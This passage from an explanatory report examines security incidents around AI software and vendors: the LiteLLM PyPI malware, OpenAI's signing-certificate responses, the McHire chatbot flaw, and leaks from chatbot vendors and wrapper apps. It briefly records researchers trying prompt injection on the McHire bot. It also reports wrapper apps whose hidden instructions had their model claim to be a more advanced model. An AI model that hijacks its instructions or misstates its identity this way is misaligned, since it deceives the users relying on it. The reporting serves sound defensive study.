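In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), named three weaknesses behind step 4. The build didn't specify a version of Trivy. The publishing credentials were permanent and stored in environment variables. Every stage of the build shared one environment, so a scanner could read publishing credentials it didn't need.

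Accounts of step 5 differ. CloudSEK (2026), a security company, wrote that LiteLLM's poisoned build produced and published the malicious versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* says the attackers seem to have bypassed the build and uploaded the files directly to PyPI. CloudSEK later told The Hacker News (2026) that the accounts describe different stages of one attack. A direct upload is the better-supported explanation, since PyPI also describes a stolen token and LiteLLM found no malicious code in its public repository. As at SolarWinds, reviewing the public source code would not have revealed the attack.

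### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. Many later reports repeat this figure, but it is probably too low. PyPI measured 2 hours 32 minutes from the upload until it blocked downloads. Integrity360 (2026), a security company, says the malware was discovered at 11:48 UTC, more than 40 minutes after the upload, and that downloads were blocked at 13:38.

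The download figures also fit the longer period better. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be nearly 3,000 a minute, whereas all versions of LiteLLM together normally get about 1,700. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives a lower count of over 40,000. Neither figure is a count of victims, because one CI server may install the same package dozens of times a day.

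Users who followed LiteLLM's advice were safe from the error, because it told them to suspect anything installed before 16:00 UTC that day.

A bug in the malware exposed the attack. Version 1.82.8 included a file that Python runs every time it starts, even in a program that never uses LiteLLM. The bug made the malware start more and more copies of itself, which crashed a computer at FutureSearch, an AI company. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that hundreds of bots filled the public warning's discussion on GitHub with spam, and that someone using the owner's account closed it as "not planned".

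### What the malware took, and from whom

The malware copied environment variables, including the ones that usually hold OpenAI and Anthropic keys. It also looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and SSH keys. Willison (2026) lists many more targets, including cryptocurrency wallets and developers' command histories, which sometimes include passwords.

The malware encrypted the data it found and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's. If that failed, it created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and put the stolen data there, according to CloudSEK. It also installed a backdoor, so removing the package wasn't enough to clean a computer.

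Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models for companies including OpenAI, is the best-documented victim of the LiteLLM releases. Smalley reports in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, and that Mercor didn't immediately answer questions about the claim. Meta confirmed that it had paused work with Mercor, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Next Web reports in *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, partly because the stolen files might reveal how AI companies train their models.

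The Hacker News lists two other confirmed victims, but attackers reached both through Trivy. The security company Checkmarx said someone used stolen credentials to enter its GitHub repositories and publish malicious files. Attackers stole about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission account on Amazon's cloud, according to the EU's incident responders.

### What the figure of 2,500 counts

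In August 2026 CloudSEK published a searchable list of more than 2,500 organisations whose secrets the attackers may have taken. It had obtained files that it believes TeamPCP stole, and it searched each one for signs of the owner, such as a server's name or a developer's work email address. CloudSEK labels some matches "high confidence", which describes how sure it is of the file's owner. It says the list doesn't prove that every organisation on it was compromised. Volkswagen, for instance, has a high-confidence entry with no exposed secrets.

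Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) reached a similar total from a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 files. The company, which tracks stolen credentials, linked 118,829 of them to 2,488 business domains. The two companies probably worked from the same stolen collection, so the similar totals support CloudSEK's method more than they confirm the victims. CloudSEK first described its 434,000 items as build pipelines, then told The Hacker News that they were captured files and records of thefts.

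Most of the data came from thefts before the LiteLLM attack, although both companies presented it mainly as the result of that attack. SOCRadar found that 2,085 of the 2,188 organisations in the records it examined (95%) already appeared before March 24, and therefore before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. Those organisations must have first lost data through Trivy or another tool. At most 103 first appeared after LiteLLM was involved, although some of the others may also have installed the malicious versions.

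The 2,500 are therefore not confirmed breaches, and most have little to do with LiteLLM. The figure is still more worrying than SolarWinds's 18,000, because the thieves had files that seem to have come from the organisations' own systems. SOCRadar found OpenAI keys belonging to 157 of the organisations. Other files contain credentials that can't be traced to an owner, so nobody knows whom to warn.

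Some of the keys still worked months later. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack* reported on August 21 that the researcher Kevin Beaumont had tested some and found them valid, although the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them. The FBI's July alert, *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), had warned that criminals working with the group were likely to use its stolen credentials long after the original attack. According to SOCRadar, the security company Sophos has confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used them.

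### Two general-purpose packages at OpenAI

AI companies also depend on general-purpose software packages. Axios, which JavaScript programs use to send web requests, has over 100 million downloads a week, according to SecurityWeek. On March 31, 2026, attackers used a maintainer's npm account to publish two malicious versions of Axios. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group it calls UNC1069, according to The Hacker News (2026).

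OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that one of those versions ran in the automated process that signs the company's Mac apps. The process had access to the signing certificate, which an attacker could use to make a fake ChatGPT app look genuine. OpenAI concluded that the malware probably failed to take the certificate because of when it ran, but replaced the certificate anyway.

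Users had until May 8 to update their apps. OpenAI didn't cancel the old certificate immediately because this could have stopped people from installing genuine apps or opening them for the first time. In the meantime, it blocked new notarisation, the Apple approval that an app needs to open on a Mac by default. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had altered its software or misused the certificate.

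OpenAI blamed two settings in its process, which chose the code to run by a label that could be moved to different code and accepted new packages no matter how recently they were published.

Another package attack reached OpenAI before the company had finished correcting the second fault. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published on May 13, reports that malware in TanStack, a set of tools for building web apps, infected two employees' computers. The malware stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories they could open. Those repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps, so the company replaced its certificates again and gave Mac users until June 12 to update.

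OpenAI had begun configuring its computers to wait before installing new package versions, but these two didn't have the setting yet. OpenAI says the setting would have prevented the download. The FBI's alert lists the malware, a self-spreading program called Mini Shai-Hulud, among TeamPCP's tools.

### What would have stopped the LiteLLM attack

Pinning means specifying which version of a package to install. A good pin also includes a hash, or checksum, of the code. A version label alone wouldn't have protected projects that used Trivy's GitHub action, because TeamPCP moved the labels. Pellam would also have to pin the packages that its packages use. A lock file does this by recording the version and hash of every package in the program. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations had no pin and took the latest version. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because its packages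 were pinned.

A delayed update, or cooldown, makes the installer ignore new versions until they reach a set age. PyPI gives three days as an example, and the FBI suggests seven.

Signed provenance is a cryptographically verifiable record of where and how a release was built. PyPI can attach one when a project publishes through its usual automated process. If the attackers had uploaded LiteLLM directly, their versions would have lacked the usual record. A missing record protects only users whose software checks for it, and provenance can't detect malicious code added during a genuine build. Adventures in Nodeland, a developer's newsletter, argues that provenance wouldn't have helped OpenAI with Axios, because the package came from the right publisher. That is a good objection to checking only the publisher's name, but checking which build produced the package might have caught a release from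 a hijacked account.

After the attack, LiteLLM replaced the permanent token that Trivy had copied with Trusted Publishing, PyPI's version of short-lived publishing credentials. PyPI gives an approved build a temporary token that the build must use almost immediately.

| Defence | Step of the LiteLLM attack it would have stopped | How an attacker could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning Trivy in LiteLLM's build | The malicious scanner running there | The pin names a label that the attacker can move |
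| Short-lived publishing credentials at LiteLLM | The upload to PyPI with a stolen token | The malware runs in the publishing job and uses the token at once |
| Signed provenance, if users require it | Installation of a version uploaded outside the usual build | The attacker alters the code during the usual build |
| Pinning LiteLLM in customers' builds | Automatic installation of the new versions | Someone updates the pin while the malicious version is available |
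| Delaying new versions of LiteLLM | Installation before PyPI blocked them | The malware stays hidden for longer than the delay |

LiteLLM also planned to run its scans and its publishing in separate environments, so that a malicious scanner couldn't reach even a temporary token.

### The cost of waiting for updates

Both pinning and delays can leave a program with a known flaw after a fix is available. In June 2026, researchers reported unrelated flaws in LiteLLM that let attackers skip the login and run commands on a server, according to SOCRadar. A company with an affected version and a strict seven-day delay would have stayed vulnerable for a week after the fix came out. During that week, attackers could have studied the fix to learn how the flaws worked.

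PyPI therefore advises companies to scan for known flaws and install security fixes immediately. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that update packages automatically, exempt security updates from the delay by default. Companies that pin versions without such a tool have to notice each fix and update the pin by hand, and a neglected pin can keep an old flaw in place for years.

A shorter delay would hold up ordinary updates less. PyPI blocked the malicious LiteLLM versions within three hours, and the malicious Axios versions were also available for only a few hours, so waiting one day would have avoided both. But FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware because a bug in it crashed the company's computer. Better-written malware could have gone unnoticed for longer, particularly if most companies were waiting for someone else to install the new version first.

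## Hiring and customer-service chatbot vendors

Many employers and shops rent a chatbot from a vendor and put their own name on it. The people who use it give personal details to a company they may never have heard of. One vendor may hold these details for thousands of clients.

Suppose Tenbury, the invented lettings agency, rents a chatbot called Ask Tenbury from a vendor called Corvane. A tenant with a broken boiler types in their address and phone number and uploads a photo of their ID card. The photo is stored on Corvane's servers, along with files from a clinic and a recruitment firm that rent the same chatbot, but the tenant assumes Tenbury has it because the page has Tenbury's logo. Only Corvane's software keeps the clients' records separate. Drift, the sales chatbot whose tokens attackers stole in 2025, was also a vendor's product on other companies' websites.

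### How two researchers got into McHire

McHire is the recruitment site that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use. Applicants chat with a bot called Olivia, made by the vendor Paradox.ai. It asks for their contact details and the shifts they can work, then gives them a personality test. In 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined the site after seeing complaints on Reddit that Olivia was giving nonsensical answers. Carroll and Curry, in *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, describe a review that took a few hours:

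1. They applied for a job and tried to manipulate Olivia with prompt injection. This failed, apparently because the bot could give only preset replies.
2. They found the page where restaurant owners log in. It directed McDonald's users to single sign-on (SSO), which lets staff use one company login for many services, but it also had a small link for "Paradox team members". They followed the link, entered 123456 as both the username and the password, and got in.
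3. The account made them administrators of a test restaurant whose listed employees all worked for Paradox. They still hadn't seen any real applicant's data.
4. They applied for one of the test restaurant's jobs and looked at how the site fetched their application. The request contained a record number, about 64,185,742.
5. They lowered the number and received another McDonald's applicant's details.

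The last step exploited an insecure direct object reference, meaning that the server returned any requested record without checking whether the user was allowed to see it. The trivial password let the researchers log in, but on its own it exposed only a test restaurant. Carroll and Curry say that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have used the record numbers in the same way.

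Each record could include the applicant's name, email address, phone number, home address and form answers. It also included a token that could be used to log in to the applicant side of McHire as that person and access the original chat messages.

Carroll and Curry couldn't find a security contact at Paradox, so they emailed people there more or less at random. They reported the problem to Paradox and McDonald's at 5:46pm Eastern time on June 30. McDonald's replied 38 minutes later, and by 7:31pm the password no longer worked. Paradox confirmed the next evening that it had fixed everything.

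### Sixty-four million records and five people

Carroll and Curry wrote that they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says that five candidates' information was viewed. The figures differ because the researchers opened only a few of the records they could have requested.

The researchers inferred the figure of 64 million from record numbers. Their own application had a number just above 64 million, and lower numbers returned other people's records, so they concluded that they could reach all the rest. They didn't download all those records or count the people in them. According to Paradox, they opened seven records to confirm the fault, and five of those contained personal information.

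Five is the better measure of the known harm. The larger figure better indicates what a criminal could have taken, but it probably overstates the number of people, because someone who applies to two restaurants may have two records and a numbering system can skip numbers. Paradox also says most of the chat records weren't connected to a candidate and contained no candidate's personal information. If that is right and there were 64 million records, fewer than 32 million contained personal details.

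Finding personal details in five of the seven opened records doesn't disprove this. If half of all the records had personal details, a random sample of seven would include at least five such records about 23% of the time, and the researchers' seven weren't a random sample.

Paradox also stressed that the researchers had access to chat interactions, "NOT job applications". This distinction means little to applicants, who give Olivia their contact details and availability in order to apply. The company's statement that Social Security numbers stayed protected is more reassuring.

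It is less certain that nobody else saw the data. Paradox says its records show that only the researchers had used the test account since 2019. That is good evidence about that account, but someone could have used another McHire account, such as a restaurant manager's, to exploit the record numbers. Paradox says that only the researchers viewed the five candidates' information, but it doesn't say whether it searched for suspicious requests from every account.

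### Malware on Paradox employees' devices

Paradox said the McHire incident affected only one client. Krebs on Security (2025) then reported on stolen passwords that could have put other clients at risk. At the end of June 2025, around the time Carroll and Curry reported the fault, malware called Nexus Stealer copied hundreds of passwords from the device of a Paradox developer in Vietnam.

Many of the passwords were weak or nearly identical. The developer at one point used the same seven-digit password for Paradox accounts belonging to Aramark, Lockheed Martin, Lowe's and Pepsi. Software that can make unlimited attempts can guess a seven-digit password almost instantly, though a thief wouldn't have needed to guess here because the passwords had already been exposed.

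Paradox confirmed the infection but said that few of the passwords still worked and that most were on the device only because the developer had moved the contents of a password manager from an old computer. It also said it had required single sign-on with multi-factor login for its partners since 2020.

That requirement would make the old client passwords much less useful, but the malware had also taken the developer's login for Okta, which provides Paradox's SSO. The password ended in 202506, so the developer may have set it in June 2025. The stolen data also included a login cookie for Okta, due to expire in December 2025, and another for Atlassian, which makes project-management software. Stolen login cookies can get a thief past multi-factor login, as happened at CircleCI. These cookies may not have worked, because a service can cancel a session before its cookie expires, and Paradox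 said it learned of the infection soon after it happened.

Similar malware had infected another Paradox employee's computer in Vietnam at the end of 2024 and stolen GitHub credentials. Krebs on Security also found that someone had apparently offered remote access to the developer's device for sale. It didn't report that anyone had used either infection to reach applicants' data. The thefts suggest that Paradox's password problems went beyond one forgotten account, but they don't explain how Carroll and Curry got in.

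Paradox announced in February 2019 that it had passed audits for two security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. It told Krebs on Security that its contractors didn't have to meet the same security standards as its staff at the time, but that this has since changed. A client that relied on those audits might not have known about the exception.

### Call recordings, credit reports and passports

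Customer-service bots can collect more sensitive material than a job application. In *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs*, Fowler (2026) reports finding three databases from Sears Home Services, an American appliance-repair company, that anyone could open in a web browser without a password. They contained about 2.1 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million call recordings with transcripts, dating from 2024 to 2026. When some customers didn't hang up after calling the company's AI assistant, Samantha, it kept recording for up to four hours and captured conversations unrelated to their appliances.

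Fowler, a researcher who looks for unprotected databases, wrote to Sears Home Services' parent company, which closed the databases the next day. The company said it had passed the message to the person who managed Samantha, but that person never replied. Fowler couldn't determine how long the databases had been open, whether anyone else had copied them, or whether Sears or a contractor ran them. Sears developed the wider system that Samantha seems to belong to, so the exposure may not have been a vendor's failure.

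Security Magazine's *1.6M Calls and Voicemails Exposed Online* (2025) describes an open database of 1.6 million phone calls and voicemails left for gyms in the United States and Canada. The database appeared to belong to Hello Gym, a contractor. Hello Gym wasn't a chatbot vendor, but the case shows how one supplier's mistake can expose the customers of many businesses.

WotNot, an Indian company whose software other businesses use to build chatbots, left 346,381 files in an open storage bucket in 2024, including passports, medical records and CVs. Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files* (2024) describes such a vendor as "an extra link in the chain" between a customer and the company they think they are dealing with. WotNot closed the bucket more than two months after researchers first warned it, according to TechRadar's *AI chatbot builder leaks hundreds of thousands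 of records online*. WotNot had about 3,000 business customers, and SC Media's *Over 346K files exposed by WotNot’s misconfigured cloud database* names Merck and the University of California among them, though the bucket may not have held any of their files.

Lenders use AI agents from CreditNirvana, another Indian vendor, to call people about unpaid debts. The company protected its data with logins and keys, but badly. *AI Debt Collection Flaws* (David, 2026) summarises two faults that the researcher Eaton Zveare found. The company had put a secret key to 315,000 call recordings in the code of a web page, where any visitor could read it. Its main platform also accepted whatever username the browser sent without checking the login token, so a visitor could pose as another user. This exposed 6.6 million accounts, some with ID cards and full credit reports.

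CreditNirvana fixed both faults on June 2, 2026, the day it learned of them. Bureau of AI's *AI debt collection platform CreditNirvana exposed 6.6 million accounts* (2026) reports that the faults may have existed for years and that the platform held data for three prominent Indian financial companies. One fault could also have let an attacker control the AI agents and run new campaigns. The attacker could presumably have used the agents to call borrowers and demand money, citing details of real debts to sound convincing.

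| Case | What gave access | How long the data was exposed | Access by anyone besides researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| McHire | A weak login, then unchecked record numbers | Unknown, though the test account dated from 2019 | Paradox found none through the test account |
| Sears Home Services | Open storage | Unknown | Unknown |
| WotNot | Open storage | More than two months after the first warning | Unknown |
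| CreditNirvana | A published key and an unchecked login | Possibly years | None reported |

"None reported" is weak evidence that no one took the data, particularly when it was in open storage. Someone can copy files from an open database without logging in, so there may be no unusual login for the owner to find. To establish who took the data, the owner needs records of individual downloads covering the whole period of exposure.

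Attackers have used stolen credentials to breach customer-service vendors, though the best examples involve support desks staffed by people rather than chatbots. IAPP's *Discord's customer service vendor breached* reports that in 2025 an intruder used a support agent's account at an outside company to read messages from users of the chat platform Discord. Protos' *Hackers breach Zendesk to extort Discord with stolen IDs* reports that the intruder tried to extort Discord and had also obtained a small number of passport and driving licence images from people who had appealed a decision about their age. CX Today's *Zendesk-Linked Contractor Breach Exposes Data of 38MN ManoMano Customers* describes another theft through a support contractor. Zendesk, whose support software the contractor reportedly used, said that stolen credentials were the cause and that its own platform wasn't compromised.

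Discord checked the agent's device for malware after the breach. If malware had copied the agent's password, a stronger one wouldn't have helped. Multi-factor login might have, unless the intruder had also stolen a session cookie. Neither measure would have protected the Sears recordings, which didn't require a login.

### Faults in shared chatbot software

Clients that build their bots on the same software can also share its weaknesses. In November 2025 the security company Varonis found a fault in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building customer-service bots. An attacker who had already compromised one bot could read its conversations and impersonate it, and could sometimes interfere with other bots in the same Google Cloud project. The news site Axios reports that Google fixed the fault in June 2026 and that neither Google nor Varonis knew of any attack that had used it (*Google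 patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, 2026).

A business that runs a chatbot on its own website can avoid giving conversations to the vendor, but it still depends on the vendor's code. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-16773* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a fault in WPBot, a support chatbot for WordPress websites. An outsider could make an affected site email its chat transcripts, with users' names and contact details, to any address they chose. Each site kept the transcripts in its own database, so its owner had to deal with the fault.

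### Who should bear the loss

If a criminal had copied the McHire records, someone would have had to warn the applicants, answer their questions and perhaps compensate them. Paradox made the mistakes, but the applicants gave their details to what looked like McDonald's.

The main argument for making Paradox pay is that it controlled the test account. Tony Smales of the consultancy ThinOps told Communications of the ACM (*You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today*) that the account was outside McDonald's SSO and that Paradox's own system for managing accounts had failed. McDonald's couldn't delete an account it didn't control, and a franchisee with one restaurant was even less able to test the software. Having one vendor fix a fault also costs less than having all its clients look for it separately. If clients always paid, vendors would have less reason to spend money on security.

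Paradox has accepted much of this argument and wrote that it takes responsibility for the issue, "Full stop." It promised a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report faults, and a way to contact its security team.

The argument for holding McDonald's responsible starts with the applicants, who used the bot because of the McDonald's name and had to use the system their restaurant had chosen. Smales describes McDonald's as the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and Paradox as the processor. He argues that McDonald's should have demanded proof that no default passwords remained before McHire went live. In *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, Fowler makes a similar argument about companies in general, writing that data a contractor loses is "still your data or the data of your customers."

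A client can also limit a loss in ways that don't depend on the vendor's code. Tenbury could choose not to have its bot collect ID cards, or require Corvane to delete chats after a month. A small vendor may not be able to pay for its clients' losses, especially if they all claim at once, as could happen if Corvane left every client's files in one publicly accessible storage bucket.

Vendors and clients may also each assume that the other is checking. Temi Adebambo, a security executive at Microsoft Gaming, told Communications of the ACM that contractors often set up a system with default passwords and expect the client to change them at handover. This explains some failures but is a poor defence for Paradox, whose own staff used the test account.

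The fairest arrangement is probably for the client to be responsible to the people affected, then recover the cost from the vendor if the vendor caused the breach. Applicants would deal only with the company they recognise, and the vendor would still have a financial reason to fix its software. In the McHire case, Paradox would bear most of the cost. The arrangement would work less well for Tenbury, which might be too small to absorb the loss if Corvane went bankrupt. Whether a client can recover anything depends largely on its contract with the vendor.

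People might also sue the vendor directly. The court never ruled on Mixpanel's argument that OpenAI's users had no right to sue it. Fortune (2026) reported in January that job applicants had sued Eightfold, a vendor that assesses candidates for companies including Microsoft and PayPal. They alleged that Eightfold "lurks in the background of job applications" and collects information they can't see or correct, violating the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. Eightfold disputes this. The case doesn't involve a data breach, but if the applicants win, hiring vendors could owe legal duties to people who never chose to deal with them.

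## Apps that sit between users and AI providers

Many people use models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google through another company's app. A wrapper app sends users' messages to an AI provider's model and shows the reply. A model aggregator does this for models from many providers. Both usually keep their own copies of conversations, which an attacker can steal without breaking into the AI provider.

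### What the app keeps

Suppose one of Tenbury's tenants installs Marlow Chat, an invented AI chatbot wrapper, from an app store. The tenant signs up with an email address, pays for a weekly plan, uploads a bank statement and asks how to explain two months of missed rent. The app sends all this to Marlow's server, which adds Marlow's instructions and API key and forwards the request to OpenAI. *LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of the usual designs for Android apps that use language models. In a riskier design, the app contacts the AI provider directly, so the key has to be on the user's phone.

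OpenAI receives the question and the statement, but as a request from Marlow's account. Marlow also has the tenant's email address and payment record, and it keeps the whole chat history so the tenant can reopen an old conversation on a new phone.

### Whose promises apply

OpenAI's contract is with Marlow. If OpenAI promises to delete requests after a month, or not to store them at all, that promise applies only to OpenAI, and Marlow can keep its own copies for years. The tenant would also struggle to get OpenAI to delete anything, because OpenAI has no account in the tenant's name.

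The tenant has to rely on Marlow's privacy policy, and on Marlow following it. Imagime Interactive, a Hong Kong company with two AI girlfriend apps, promised to process data "with a high degree of prudence". But researchers at the news site Cybernews found that anyone with a link could read users' intimate chats with the apps, according to BetaNews' *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images*.

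Users can easily mistake a wrapper for the AI provider, since wrappers advertise the models by name. Some also mislead users about which model they use. Ibrahim's team found two apps that instructed their model to identify itself as a more advanced version. One of them requested the cheaper GPT-3.5 but described the model as GPT-4 in its hidden instructions.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service isn't available. They tested 24 model connections at three of these services by comparing the answers with each model's usual patterns, and 11 failed. Such tests can't prove which model answered, but customers who don't know who is running the model can't know whose data retention rules apply.

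### A seller's claims about OmniGPT

OmniGPT let people use several companies' models through one account. In January 2025 someone calling themselves Gloomer claimed to have stolen its data. They were asking $100 for it on January 24, according to teiss' *OmniGPT allegedly suffers massive data breach, exposing 30,000 users*. CyberInsider's *OmniGPT allegedly breached, 34 million user messages leaked* says the data appeared on BreachForums, a hacking forum, on February 9.

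Gloomer claimed to have all the messages between users and the chatbot, links to uploaded files, and about 30,000 users' email addresses and phone numbers. Some of the files allegedly contained API keys, passwords and billing information.

Reports differ on what the figure of 34 million counts. CyberInsider describes 34 million interactions with the chatbot, but SiliconANGLE's *AI aggregator OmniGPT reportedly breached, leaking sensitive user data online* (2025) describes 34 million lines of conversation. Divided among 30,000 users, the figure comes to more than 1,100 each. That would be a lot of messages for an average user, but 1,100 lines would be far fewer messages, because one answer can run to dozens of lines. The data may also have included chats from people whose contact details weren't in it.

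Some of the data was probably genuine. CISO2CISO's *OmniGPT AI Chatbot Alleged Breach* lists university assignments, WhatsApp screenshots and police verification certificates among the files, a mix that would take a lot of work to fake. But the totals come from a seller with a reason to exaggerate. According to NHI Management Group, OmniGPT has not confirmed the breach, and how the attacker got in has not been disclosed.

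### Chat & Ask AI's open database

The Turkish company Codeway claims more than 50 million users for its wrapper app, Chat & Ask AI. The app kept their chats in Firebase, a Google service that gives developers a ready-made database and login system. Developers write the rules for who can read which records, and a safe rule lets users read only their own chats.

Codeway's Firebase settings for its AI chat app let outsiders read users' private conversations. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* explains that Firebase's defaults make it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user, and that in this app such a user could reach the stored data. McHire had a similar fault, because it did not check whether users were allowed to see the records whose numbers they requested.

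A security researcher known as Harry found the database and reported having access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Harry copied and analysed a sample of about a million messages from 60,000 users. The exposed data included questions about painless suicide and making methamphetamine, along with the times of the messages and the models people had used.

The sample shows that the database held real and very private conversations, but the sample covered only about 0.3% of the claimed messages. Harry's own figures also vary. AppleInsider's *Highly insecure AI apps in the App Store* reports a tweet in which Harry counted 380 million messages from more than 18 million users, which is more messages from fewer people. The reports don't explain the difference. Firehound, Harry's public list of leaky apps, gave a total of more than 406 million for the app, but that included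 all exposed files and records, not only messages.

Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* reports that Harry alerted Codeway on January 20, 2026, and that it is hard to tell whether anyone else had copied the data. Codeway fixed the fault within hours in Chat & Ask AI and in its other apps, which had also exposed users' data (Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026)).

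### Open servers at Vyro AI and 302.ai

Cybernews found two other large exposures. One was a log server belonging to Vyro AI, the company behind the apps ImagineArt, Chatly and Chatbotx. *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* (Today's General Counsel) reports that the server was leaking 116GB of logs as the apps produced them. It held only several days' worth, but anyone who returned regularly could have collected much more. The logs included authentication tokens, which might have let a thief use people's accounts.

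In October 2026, Cybernews reported that 302.ai, an aggregator, had left 17.6 million files in open cloud storage. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), more than 144,000 of them were AI chat logs containing personal information. Those logs were less than 1% of the files, but the rest included business documents.

| Service | How the data got out | Reported total | What outsiders checked | Access by criminals |
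|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGPT | Someone claimed to have stolen it | 34 million lines of chat and 30,000 users' contact details | Samples and some files | Claimed by the seller |
| Vyro AI | Open log server | 116GB of logs | Researchers found the server | Unknown |
| Chat & Ask AI | Faulty database rules | 300 million messages from 25 million users | About a million messages from 60,000 users | Unknown |
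| 302.ai | Open cloud storage | 17.6 million files | Researchers identified 144,000 chat logs | None confirmed |

Only OmniGPT's data was reportedly for sale. The other three companies left data where a thief could have taken it.

### Two million prompts with false secrets

OpenRouter is an aggregator that lets developers connect once and then use more than 600 models hosted by over 80 providers (Rašić, 2026, *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*). Developers can ask it to use only providers that promise zero data retention, but OpenRouter doesn't run those providers' servers.

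From July to November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos tested whether such promises held. They sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing fake secrets that existed nowhere else, such as an Amazon cloud key for an empty account. If someone tried to use a key, the researchers could tell which prompt it came from. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the test revealed break-ins at three providers, theft of prompts, and services that ignored zero-retention settings.

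Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Dragos* that none of the three providers knew about the intruders until Dragos contacted them, although the earliest break-in was in mid-July. The test can miss thefts, because a thief may copy a prompt without trying the key. It also can't show how many real customers had their prompts read.

On November 22, OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each one provider's connection to one model. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It hadn't named the three providers by December 1, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Dragos named one company with exposed data, the Chinese AI developer MiniMax. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the data included material from users who had opted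 out of storage.

Rašić argues that the providers only broke their promises and that this was not a security breach. That is probably right about some of the endpoints, but it doesn't fit the three providers that had intruders, because the intruders could have copied prompts before the providers deleted them.

### Surveys of AI apps

Three surveys looked for security faults across many AI apps, but they measured different things.

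| Apps tested | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,950 Android apps that probably used language models | Searched the code, then had software operate the app and record its traffic | Outsiders could use the model freely through 120 apps |
| 38,630 Android apps that claimed AI features | Searched the code for credentials and cloud addresses | 72% contained at least one "secret", and the searches led to 285 open databases |
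| 200 iPhone apps | Scanned for the Firebase fault | 103 had it |

The first survey, by Ibrahim's team, found faults that mostly cost developers money. In 65 of the successful attacks, the team's software only had to extract a credential that the developer had written into the app. The total of 120 is probably too low, because the software often couldn't find the chat screen. When the researchers opened the screen by hand in 40 apps where this had happened, the software broke into 18 of them. One developer ignored the team's warning for months and replied only after attackers had run up charges on the app's account.

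TechRadar's *Shock report claims Android apps have leaked over 730TB of user data* summarises the second survey, which Cybernews ran. The "secrets" included project identifiers, and few were keys to AI models, so the figure of 72% sounds worse than it is. A stolen AI provider key normally lets the thief send new requests but not read old conversations.

Some keys embedded in apps have become more dangerous. Google used to tell developers that certain keys, such as those for maps, were safe to put in apps. CloudSEK's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Top Android Apps Now Expose Gemini AI* explains that if a developer later turns on Gemini in the same Google project, that project's existing keys can work for Gemini too, without any warning.

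The open databases are more worrying for users. Cybernews found tables labelled as a proof of concept in 42% of them, or about 120, a sign that someone had already got in and shown they could change the data. Many owners had still left the databases open.

Harry's scan found open data in about half the apps, while Cybernews found it in less than 1%. One likely reason is that Cybernews counted only databases with no login, while Chat & Ask AI's database let in anyone who created a login. Harry may also have picked apps that looked careless. The often-repeated figure of 196 leaky apps out of 198 describes Firehound's list and is not a survey result. heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps* notes that the criteria for including apps on the list are unclear.

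### What app stores and AI providers can check

Apple reviews every app before it enters the App Store, usually within 24 to 48 hours. According to heise online, automated tools and human reviewers mainly look for malware and violations of Apple's rules, and apparently don't inspect the developer's servers. The reviewers could therefore approve Marlow's app without learning that anyone can read its database. Marlow could also change the database's access rules after approval.

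A store can remove an app after someone reports a fault, but that doesn't shut down the server behind it. Ibrahim's team found two apps that were no longer on Google Play but whose connections to their models still worked. Chats stored by a removed app could also stay online.

OpenAI can see Marlow's requests and might notice a sudden rise in traffic, but it can't see how Marlow stores old chats. If Marlow breaks OpenAI's rules, OpenAI can suspend its account. That stops new answers but doesn't delete anything from Marlow's database.

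Providers also forbid the resale of API keys, and some bar access from certain countries, but Zhang and colleagues found 17 shadow APIs in use. Fifteen had operators with no verifiable identity, and four had closed by the time the researchers published. Customers of those four may have no one to contact about their stored prompts.

Google ran one of the app stores that offered Chat & Ask AI, hosted the app's database and supplied one of its models. Codeway was responsible for the database rules, but Google was probably best placed to prevent the same mistake across many apps by making Firebase's default settings stricter.

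### When an aggregator is worth using

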